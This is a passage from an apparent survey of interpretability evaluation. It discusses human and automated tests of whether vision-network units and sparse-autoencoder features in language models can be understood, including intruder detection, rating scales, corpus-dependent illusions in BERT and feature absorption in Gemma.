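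How well people predicted a unit varied far more within a network than between networks. The team found no meaningful relation between this and either how sparsely the unit fires or how concentrated its activation is in one part of the image. Rarely active units might seem easier to predict, since a unit that responds to one particular thing should be active on few images.

A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

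$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The 2023 study had no group without reference images. If such a group would have scored about 50%, as people without references did in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, the reference photographs raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on these extreme queries.

### Less extreme photographs

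The main comparison took its references and queries from the extremes of each unit's activations, as Borowski and colleagues had done. The team split the 180 photographs with the highest activations among 20 trials as references and used the next 20 as queries. The strongly activating queries were therefore in about the top 0.02% of ImageNet's million or so training photographs. The team chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the other end.

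For ResNet-50 and the version of it pre-trained on 400 million images, Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the references extreme but drew the queries from closer to the middle. For illustration, the last column of the table gives the distance between the two queries, in standard deviations, for a unit whose activations follow a bell curve.

| Level | Source of the strong query | Photographs in a million that activate the unit more | Distance between queries |
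| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Just below the references | About 200 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 10,000 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 50,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 150,000 | 2.1 |

If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, its activations for two random photographs differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, so even the "very hard" pairs are further apart than a typical pair.

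Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the medium level and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic images as references, it fell almost to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues chart the averages without printing them, and write on their summary page that interpretability "breaks down dramatically". They mistakenly did not use the same 80 units at every level, but the decline looks the same for the 63 units that the levels share.

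Almost every unit was harder to predict at ordinary strengths, but the size of the drop was not strongly related to the unit's score on the easy test. Choosing the units with the clearest top examples is therefore not a reliable way to find units that are clear at ordinary strengths.

Some of the decline would happen even if people understood a unit equally well at every strength, because the two queries are more alike at the harder levels. Suppose a person estimates each photograph's activation with a random error of fixed size, large enough that they score 80% on the easy level. With the bell-curve distances above, they would score about 71% on the medium level, 65% on the hard level and 60% on the very hard one. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people misunderstand what the unit detects. They may have a rough idea that lets them separate the extremes but is too coarse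 to rank anything else. Either way, they can't say much about how the unit responds to an ordinary photograph.

### Is the harder test fair?

The references and the harder queries could show different behaviours of the same unit. If one kind of image produced a small, separate peak of very strong activations, references from that peak would not help with queries from elsewhere in the unit's activation distribution. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such peaks in 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the harder queries probably show the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones.

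The check has two weaknesses. The harder test used two networks, neither of which was GoogLeNet, and a smooth hump can contain more than one kind of image, as the news-story histograms showed for topics. For example, an invented unit might respond to cats in 1% of photographs, with an average strength of 5, and to cars in another 10%, with an average strength of 1. If both sets of activations fall off exponentially, the histogram slopes down smoothly with no second peak. Out of a million photographs, practically all of the 200 that activate the unit most strongly would show cats. At the 99th percentile of activation, 81% of the photographs would show cars, and at the 95th, 96% would.

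Participants who had seen nine cats would have no reason to choose the car, so it would be unfair to conclude that nobody can understand the unit. But the strongest examples would still have taught them the wrong thing about most of the unit's activity, and a reader of such a display needs to know that.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

The 2023 study cost about $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, so they released their data to help others build automated substitutes.

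Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, score a unit by the average similarity between the five images that activate it most. They measure similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of an image network. To check this against people, they simulated the forced-choice task with a program that finds each query's greatest similarity to any of the nine strong references and chooses the query with the higher value. The program's agreement with human choices reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for the early layers of ResNet-50. Agreement was weaker for later layers, so they did the rest of their analysis on an early layer.

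The simulated participant also did worse as the queries became less extreme. Directions found by clustering a layer's activations were easier to predict than single units at every level of difficulty, but accuracy on them fell too. The score could not have shown this decline because it uses only the five strongest images, so two units that share those images get the same score whatever they do at lower strengths.

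A later score matches people much better. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the machine interpretability score. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a query $q$ and the nine images in a reference set $E$. With $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the strong and weak references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the strong and weak queries, the program computes

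$$\Delta^+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta^- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

and estimates the probability of a correct choice as

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak query has 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta^+ - \Delta^- = 0.3 - (-0.1) = 0.4$, and with an illustrative $\alpha$ of 5, $p$ is 0.88. The constant $\alpha$ is the only number fitted to human answers, and the team used just 5% of the human-scored units to fit it.

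The score measures similarity with DreamSim, which combines several image networks and was tuned to match human judgements of which pictures look alike. The correlation between the score and human accuracy was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Each unit's human accuracy is estimated from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 across units. With LPIPS in place of DreamSim, the correlation across units was about 0.5.

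The team also tested whether the score could predict how well people would do on new units. It picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had yet tested in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people. Scores averaged 0.99 in the high group and about 0.6 in the low group. People did best on the high group and worst on the low group, with randomly chosen units in between.

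The close match makes the program useful as an inexpensive substitute for participants. The program only measures how much photographs resemble one another, without any information about what a unit detects, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise in the data allows. People's success with extreme queries may therefore depend largely on how alike a unit's extreme photographs look. This fits the suspicion from the covering experiment that resemblance accounts for part of the advantage of photographs.

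Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). When they recomputed the score with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles instead of the extremes, no network averaged above about 0.80, roughly the lowest average with the extreme queries.

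They also tried the score on SAE features in a small exploratory comparison without human participants. One GoogLeNet layer scored 0.912, and SAEs trained on it scored about the same. A less interpretable layer of ResNet-50 scored 0.854, and an SAE with ten times as many features as the layer has units scored 0.922. The SAE may have helped where the units were unclear, but these scores come from extreme queries, so they don't show whether its features are easier to predict at ordinary strengths.

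### Grading a feature's firings at every strength

In language models, the comparable evidence concerns labels. Templeton and colleagues wrote down what four features in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to mean: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. For each feature, a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, then graded how well the text fitted that meaning, using roughly 1,000 activations at all strengths.

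The strongest firings all fit their feature's label very well, and the fit got worse as the activation weakened. The strongest firings of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker firings include references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and it sometimes fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part.

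These features are a favourable sample, because the researchers chose them for their straightforward meanings so that the grading would be reliable. They suggest several reasons for the weaker fit, and each has a different consequence for the reader:

| Possible reason | What it would mean for the label |
| --- | --- |
| Activation tracks the model's confidence that the concept is present | The label is right, and weak firings are doubtful cases |
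| The feature fires weakly on related ideas | The label is too narrow |
| The SAE separates features imperfectly, or features interfere with one another | The label may be right, and some weak firings are errors |
| The label is slightly wrong | The mistake is hidden at the top and visible only lower down |

A landmark in San Francisco could be a related idea or a sign that the label should have been broader, and readers can't tell which from the grades.

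Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the weakest activations. They report that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse, and they argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a feature does to the output, but much weaker for someone who uses the feature as a detector and flags every text on which it is active, because most of the flags will come from weak activations.

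Like an activation histogram, the grading leaves out texts where the feature should have fired but did not. Templeton and colleagues found these misses harder to measure, partly because it is hard to collect texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

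### Reading a page of top examples

Researchers still judge features by their strongest examples. *ScopeSAE* (2026) evaluates each SAE by sampling 100 features that pass filters for activation strength and number of contexts. GPT-4o then describes and scores each feature from its top-activating contexts. An average of these scores is evidence about strong activations, and the experiments above give little reason to extend it to weaker ones.

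The invented feature from earlier fires 9,000 times near 1, 900 times near 5 and 100 times near 20. Suppose a label fits all the firings near 20, 80% of those near 5 and 30% of those near 1. The 20 top examples all fit the label, but only 35% of all firings do, or 54% when firings are weighted by activation.

More top examples would not help, because they all come from the same 100 firings. If a label fits all of 20 randomly chosen firings, a reader can be 95% confident that it fits at least 86% of the feature's firings. Twenty top examples support no such conclusion about firings outside those 100.

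A reader can also test inputs that resemble the activating examples, as Templeton and colleagues did with a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. The feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero, and on invalid inputs to functions. It did not fire on typos in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. A page of activating examples would be unlikely to include those typos.

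## How do people rate features from their dashboards?

In the vision experiments, people had to predict which image activates a unit. Most studies of language models have given raters an easier task, in which they look at a feature's examples and say whether the feature seems interpretable. Researchers have used such ratings to argue that SAE features are easier to understand than neurons, and that one kind of SAE is as interpretable as another. The studies differ in what the raters saw and what a good rating means.

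### From yes or no to a 14-point scale

An Anthropic team ran an early study of this kind in 2022. It had built language models with a new activation function, the formula that converts a neuron's input into its activation. In this function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones, which the team hoped would make each neuron respond to one kind of thing. Three team members rated neurons from models with and without SoLU, not knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages with strong firings highlighted in red. Raters counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category covered at least 80% of the strongest firings.

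In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons and about 35% of the ordinary ones passed. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%, a gap of only about one standard error with 60 neurons in each group.

The team later became more pessimistic about the measure. The raters had seen only the strongest activations, and SoLU favours strong activations that are easy to interpret. Other things the network represents can remain in the weak activations. SoLU may therefore have been rated higher because it moved those things into activations the raters didn't see.

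Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wanted to avoid this weakness when they compared features with neurons. They divided each feature's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and had a rater score intervals from the whole range. The rater was one of the authors, who had helped to write the scoring rubric, and he did not know whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. He first formed an interpretation from the examples in all the intervals and from the output tokens the feature raises. He then gave points as follows:

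| Question | Points |
| --- | --- |
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the highlighted tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the raised output tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some raised tokens do not fit, are their weights clearly separate from those of the tokens that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because full marks for the raised tokens leave no misfits for the extra point to reward.

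The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, so he could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this threshold very subjective. Small differences in judgement could not explain a 12-point gap. The absolute score is harder to interpret, because 6 of the 14 points depend on how confident the rater is and how specific his interpretation is. None of the points depends on whether the interpretation holds for text he has not seen.

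### Yes, maybe and no

Later studies mostly compared one kind of dictionary with another, and used simpler scales. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested a type of SAE that decides separately whether a feature is on and how strongly. Raters looked at dashboards made with the SAE-VIS library and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether there was an explanation of each feature's behaviour, particularly of its strongest examples. They also wrote the explanation down.

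Five people rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The features appeared in random order, with nothing to show which SAE, layer or part of the model they came from. However, because of a debugging problem, the raters judged the features from Gemma's attention layers separately and knew they were doing so.

The team paired each feature from a Gated SAE with one from an ordinary SAE that the same person had rated, from the same layer and part of the same model, so that a lenient rater or an unusually clear layer would affect both equally. They scored "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). The average difference would be about the same if the Gated feature were rated one label higher in one pair out of eight and the ratings matched in the rest. The team concluded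 that Gated features are at least comparable to ordinary ones, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study of JumpReLU SAEs, Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, the last of which keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations at each token. The 81 SAEs covered these three designs, three parts of Gemma 2 9B, three layers and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, in random order, giving 405 ratings. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activations and decided whether the feature was "mostly monosemantic". The three designs received similar ratings.

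Each design received 135 ratings, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a 10-point difference between two designs could easily go undetected. The percentages are not comparable with those from the Gated study, although both studies used the same three words for ratings. A feature with clear top examples and confusing lower-ranked ones could get a "Yes" in the Gated study and a "No" in this one.

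In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared transcoder and SAE features by judging their strongest examples. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. The researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder for one layer of the small model Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs to the same layer. They shuffled the features, recorded whether each one's strongest examples seemed to show an interpretable pattern, and checked which features came from the transcoder only after judging all 100.

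The two groups were about equally interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues take this as a further sign that transcoders are no worse than SAEs. But with 50 features in each group, the comparison might have missed a true difference of 15 points.

### Writing a rule and testing it

In all of these studies, raters judged features by the examples they were shown. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a test on new text. C2R is a training method that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several features, and the team needed to know whether their automated interpretability score could replace human ratings.

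Three annotators at a university each worked through 30 features from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, an annotator read passages that activate it, ordered by activation strength and with the activating words highlighted, and wrote one sentence of up to 30 words about what the feature responds to. The annotator then read 15 new passages and marked those on which they expected the feature to fire. Each person made 450 predictions in total.

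Even a simple-looking feature can require a decision at this stage. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the highlighted words are "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", in passages about a bowl, the Moon's craters and a mosquito bite. A language model gave the rule as words describing round or circular shapes. One of the new passages mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition. Two people could both find the original examples coherent and still disagree about whether to mark this use of "round", because one thinks the feature detects shapes and the other thinks it detects the word itself.

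The annotators' predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini in 97.3% of cases, and the resulting feature scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the model's. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the annotators were right, but GPT-5-mini was right about 92% of the time on larger samples of features from the same kinds of SAE. If the 30 features are typical, the 97.3% agreement implies that the annotators were right between roughly 89% and 95% of the time.

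The annotators and the model also agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Two readers who are each right 92% of the time and make independent errors would agree on only about 85% of the passages. So the annotators and the model probably failed on the same passages, which suggests that the mistakes come more from the features or the examples than from who reads them.

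The test is still fairly easy. In the printed case, about five of the 15 new passages describe something round, and most of the rest are snippets on unrelated subjects. Someone who marked none of the 15 would be right about two-thirds of the time.

### Coherence, confidence and prediction

A high rating can mean different things depending on the question the rater answered:

| What the rating measures | The rater's question | Where it was used |
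| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent coherence | Do these examples have something in common? | Anthropic's SoLU study, Dunefsky and colleagues |
| Confidence in a rule | Can I say what the feature responds to, and how sure am I? | Bricken and colleagues, the Gated and JumpReLU studies |
| Prediction | Will the feature fire on this new text? | Jin and colleagues |

A rater can find a feature's examples coherent and be confident in a rule that is wrong. The examples of the "round" feature are coherent whichever rule is right, so a coherence rating can't show whether the rater has understood the feature correctly. Confidence can also mislead, because a rater who notices only one possible rule will be more confident than one who notices two. Only prediction can show that a rule is wrong, and only if plausible rules give different predictions for some of the new cases.

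In the vision experiments, people sometimes chose the right image for no reason that the researchers could identify. A person may therefore be able to predict what activates a feature without being able to write down a rule. Such a feature would count as uninterpretable under a protocol that requires a written explanation.

### What distorts the ratings

Researchers often rated the features themselves, as in the SoLU study, the comparison of features with neurons, and the transcoder study. Hiding the source of each feature protects the comparison between groups, because a generous rater is generous to all of them. But researchers who are used to finding patterns in dashboards, or hope to find them, will still rate more features as interpretable in every group.

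Standards also differ between people who work on the same project. In the SoLU study, two raters found about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the third found about 20%, while all three found about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. After discussing the difference, the researchers concluded that the stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak firings. The measured benefit of SoLU was therefore about 20 percentage points for two raters and about 40 for the third.

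The Gated and JumpReLU studies could not detect such differences on individual features, because only one person rated each feature. In the Gated study, for example, five people each rated a different 30 of the 150 Pythia features.

Hiding a feature's source from raters may also fail in less obvious ways than the lapse with Gemma's attention layers. Ordinary SAEs tend to have many weak activations, which a Gated SAE's threshold removes. If the pages included the usual activation histogram, a rater who knew both designs might have guessed which one a feature came from.

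The "Maybe" rating is another problem, since researchers must decide afterwards how to count it. Suppose that 100 features from dictionary A receive 50 "Yes", 20 "Maybe" and 30 "No", and 100 from dictionary B receive 40 "Yes", 45 "Maybe" and 15 "No". Dictionary A scores higher if only "Yes" counts as interpretable, by 50 to 40, but B scores higher if "Maybe" counts too, by 85 to 70.

| How "Maybe" counts | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
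| --- | --- | --- |
| As "No" | 50% interpretable | 40% interpretable |
| As "Yes" | 70% interpretable | 85% interpretable |
| As halfway (0, 1, 2) | 1.20 on average | 1.25 on average |

Either dictionary can score higher, depending on whether "Maybe" ratings count as interpretable. Raters who are reluctant to dismiss a feature will say "Maybe" more often, so counting it favors vague features.

Statistical tests can make a sample look larger than it is. The confidence intervals in *Jumping Ahead* treat every rating as an independent observation, but five ratings come from each SAE, and features from one training run may be clear or muddled together. If the correlation between features from the same SAE is $\rho$ and there are $m$ features from each, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

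$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With $m = 5$ and an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the confidence intervals should be about 18% wider. The problem is more serious in the transcoder study because its 100 features come from one transcoder and one SAE. They are good evidence about those two dictionaries but weak evidence about the two methods. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues' 412 intervals come from only 162 features and neurons, and intervals from the same feature share an interpretation.

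### Spotting the intruder

Intruder detection avoids several of these problems because each question has a right answer. A person sees several examples and has to find the one that does not activate the feature. Researchers first used a version of this test on topic models, programs that sort words into topics, by asking people which word in a list did not belong.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features. They wanted a measure that needs no written label, because a score based on a label depends on both how clear the feature is and how well someone described it. They also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a sentence. They consider a feature interpretable if a person understands it intuitively and can therefore tell activating examples from non-activating ones.

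They tested features from four SAEs, each trained on a different layer of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. A trial works like this:

1. A program chooses one of the ten deciles of the feature's activation distribution at random and draws four activating examples from it, each 32 tokens long.
2. It adds an intruder, a passage that activates some other feature but not this one.
3. It highlights the active tokens in the four examples, and about the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder.
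4. The judge picks the intruder from the five passages. Guessing is right 20% of the time.

The human judges were the authors. They did not know which decile the examples came from, and the program shuffled the features so that they would rarely see the same one several times in a row.

People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, most of which had about 10 to 20 trials. They found it 78% of the time on the deciles with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

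These figures are better than they look beside the two-choice results from vision. Suppose a person recognises the intruder in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1 - k}{5}$$

An accuracy of 65% gives a $k$ of about 0.56, which would give 78% in a test with two choices. The scores for single features are rough, because someone who guessed in all 15 trials for a feature would score above 30% about one time in six. The low group therefore probably misses some features that nobody can make sense of.

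People were less accurate with weak activations, as in the vision experiments, but still well above chance. For features that were clear overall, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles. This does not contradict the vision results, because people in those experiments had to apply what they learned from extreme photographs to ordinary ones. Here all four activating examples come from the same decile, so people see weak activations alongside other weak activations. A feature's weak activations can be recognisable even if its top examples would not teach people to recognise them.

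### Do the judges agree?

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 50 trials per feature. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, so people and the model tended to do well on the same features. People did somewhat better than the model on most features. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the model is not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. Some of the human advantage may come from practice, since a person who saw the same feature in ten or more trials could learn it along the way, while the model started afresh in every trial.

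Other language models gave similar results, except for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. It found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated least with the human scores (0.64). A low score from a weak judge therefore gives little information about the feature.

To measure agreement between people, Paulo and Belrose had two human labellers judge a smaller set of 40 features. The two labellers' scores had a correlation of 0.87, and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one labeller's and 0.69 with the other's. Each feature had only three to five trials, so the scores are very noisy. Two people who judged different trials would be unlikely to reach 0.87 unless nearly every feature were either very clear or very unclear. The labellers probably judged the same trials, in which case their agreement partly reflects how easy each trial was, not only how clear each feature is.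 They were also familiar with this kind of material, and we don't know how well two people new to it would agree.

### An intruder from another decile

In a variation, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different decile than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, with no human participants. Paulo and Belrose reasoned that if a feature only marks whether one thing is present, its examples should look the same at every strength, and the judge should do no better than the 20% expected from guessing. If a feature tracks something that varies by degree, nearby deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easy, and a strong example among weak ones should be as easy to find as a weak one among strong ones.

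The results fit neither description. Llama found the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four examples came from the highest. When the other four came from low deciles, Llama almost never did better than chance. When the intruder was a strong example among weak ones, Llama was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both simple on-off markers and monosemantic. They also see no clear evidence of features that perfectly track a matter of degree. A plausible explanation for the below-chance result is that judges look for the passage that fits least, and a strong example is usually the clearest instance of whatever the feature detects. A judge is therefore least likely to reject a strong example placed among four vaguer passages, while a vague example stands out among four clear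 ones. This explanation fits the finding that features in Claude 3 Sonnet match their labels less well at weaker activations.

### A cheaper score, and what the test can miss

Automating intruder detection still takes a fairly capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a small program. It works like the embedding score described earlier, but compares new passages with examples that do and do not activate the feature instead of with a written interpretation. The machine interpretability score for image networks compares photographs in much the same way.

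The approach worked much less well for text, where its correlation with human scores was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. When the program had to tell one decile from another, its score was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, except for the highest decile, where it was between 0.64 and 0.70. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the program representing the passage as a whole, which makes it insensitive to the highlighted token. Passages that activate the same feature may share only one word, or the role that word plays, whereas photographs that activate the same channel tend to look alike.

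The highlighting could also make the task too easy. Paulo and Belrose note that many features are active on several tokens in a passage, sometimes adjacent ones. The program highlights a matching number of tokens in the intruder but chooses them at random. If four passages have a highlighted phrase and the fifth has scattered highlights, a judge can find the intruder without understanding any of the passages.

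The intruders are also passages chosen only because they don't activate the feature, so a person who notices that the other four passages are about cooking can pass without knowing whether the feature responds to recipes, ingredients or the word "oven".

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* applies intruder detection to features of a protein model, using stretches of protein with highlighted amino acids, the building blocks of the chain. It treats whether a feature is coherent, whether anyone can describe it, and whether the description predicts anything as separate questions. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no people took part. Of 141 features, 17 reached an accuracy of at least 50%.

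The researchers then replaced the judge with a rule that considered only which amino acids were highlighted. Across all trials, the rule was right 36% of the time and Claude 34%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. The test had mostly measured whether a feature kept firing on the same amino acid. The researchers recommend intruders whose highlighted amino acids match those in the activating examples, so that a judge has to notice the surrounding context. For text, an equivalent intruder would contain the feature's usual word in a context where the feature stays off.

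## How can a set of true examples give a false picture?

A reader can misunderstand a feature even when every activating example on its page is accurate. The examples come from one corpus and leave out every text on which the feature did not fire. The highlighting marks where the feature fired, but something else in the text may have caused it to fire. Readers also tend to stop looking once they find a rule that fits.

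### A different corpus, a different meaning

The best-known case is neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports which sentences activate this neuron most strongly in different datasets. The top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels described people taking objects out of something, such as a business card out of a pocket. Anyone who had seen only one of these three lists would have had a convincing label for the neuron, but that label would not have fit the other two lists.

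The team then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. BERT puts a marker at the start of each sentence, and they used its 768 activations at that marker to represent the sentence. They chose neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly in each of four datasets. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were the top ten or a random selection. A pattern was any property that at least three sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

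| Dataset | Sentences searched | Neurons for which both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | 3 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | 8 of 8 |
| Random selection from Wikipedia | 203,736 | 6 of 6 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 |

Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets (80%), but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). The counts in the table add up to 25, so each set probably comes from one neuron on one dataset. The team may therefore have judged fewer than 25 different neurons.

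The patterns mostly did not carry over between datasets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The team reports this average but not the share of neurons that kept one pattern throughout, which can't have been above half if no neuron had more than four patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues name three causes:

- **Narrow datasets.** Each dataset covers its own slice of English, and a simple classifier could usually tell from the activations which dataset a sentence came from. The strongest sentences in each dataset are therefore extremes of a different kind of text.
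- **Similar sentences lie close together.** The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours that share a topic, whatever the direction means, and annotators found patterns about as often for random directions. Sets with a pattern scored higher on a measure of this closeness than sets without one (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004), though both scores are near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 1.
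- **Annotator error.** One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences also appear disproportionately often in the neurons' top-ten lists. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest fill 48% of the places in these lists. The changing patterns persisted when the team left these sentences out.

The neurons do have some meaning, however. For 915 common words, the team checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets. A neuron can therefore have a real relation to a word in novels that doesn't hold in Wikipedia.

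Van der Ben and colleagues labelled and scored the same SAE features on the Pile, Wikipedia, code from GitHub and C4, another collection of web text. A feature's detection score on one corpus only weakly predicted its scores on the others, with an intraclass correlation of 0.15 for Pythia-160M and 0.41 for a model with 8 billion parameters. This is indirect evidence that SAE features may behave inconsistently across corpora, though one might expect them to be more consistent than neurons, which are often polysemantic.

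Some of this variation between corpora is legitimate, because Wikipedia contains little Python code for a Python feature to fire on. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 no more than expected by chance, although both corpora are general web text. Sampling also explains part of the instability, since Pythia's detection scores were nearly as inconsistent between samples from a single corpus as between corpora.

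### Missed firings

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that appears to detect words starting with S. It is feature 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fires on every S-word and nothing else. But it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead.

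The model can still tell that "short" begins with S. To find out how, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's activations, and compared its direction for S with the features' directions. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

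The team then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed one feature at a time. Removing feature 1085, the "short" feature, hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of that feature's direction, removing it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had come to represent the initial S in place of the general "starts with S" feature, which the team calls feature absorption.

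Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activations on "short" are then $s + t$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction reconstructs them with both features at activation 1, for a penalty of 2. Suppose instead that the "short" feature writes $s + t$ and the S feature stays off whenever "short" appears. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one feature is on, and the penalty falls to the length of $s + t$, about 1.41.

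The change can also happen gradually. If the "short" feature writes $t + \delta s$ and the S feature drops to $1 - \delta$ on "short", the reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and the penalty is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, so training pushes towards full absorption.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with known features. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature did not fire where the specific one was present. When the general feature varied in strength, the SAE's version still fired there but too weakly, in one case at 0.22 instead of 1. A partly absorbed word would therefore appear among a feature's weak examples, where a reader could easily mistake it for noise.

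The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes a case only if the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. A program can list every word that starts with S to check a feature against, but few concepts can be listed this way.

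In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for missed firings without using a description of each feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples for a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires.

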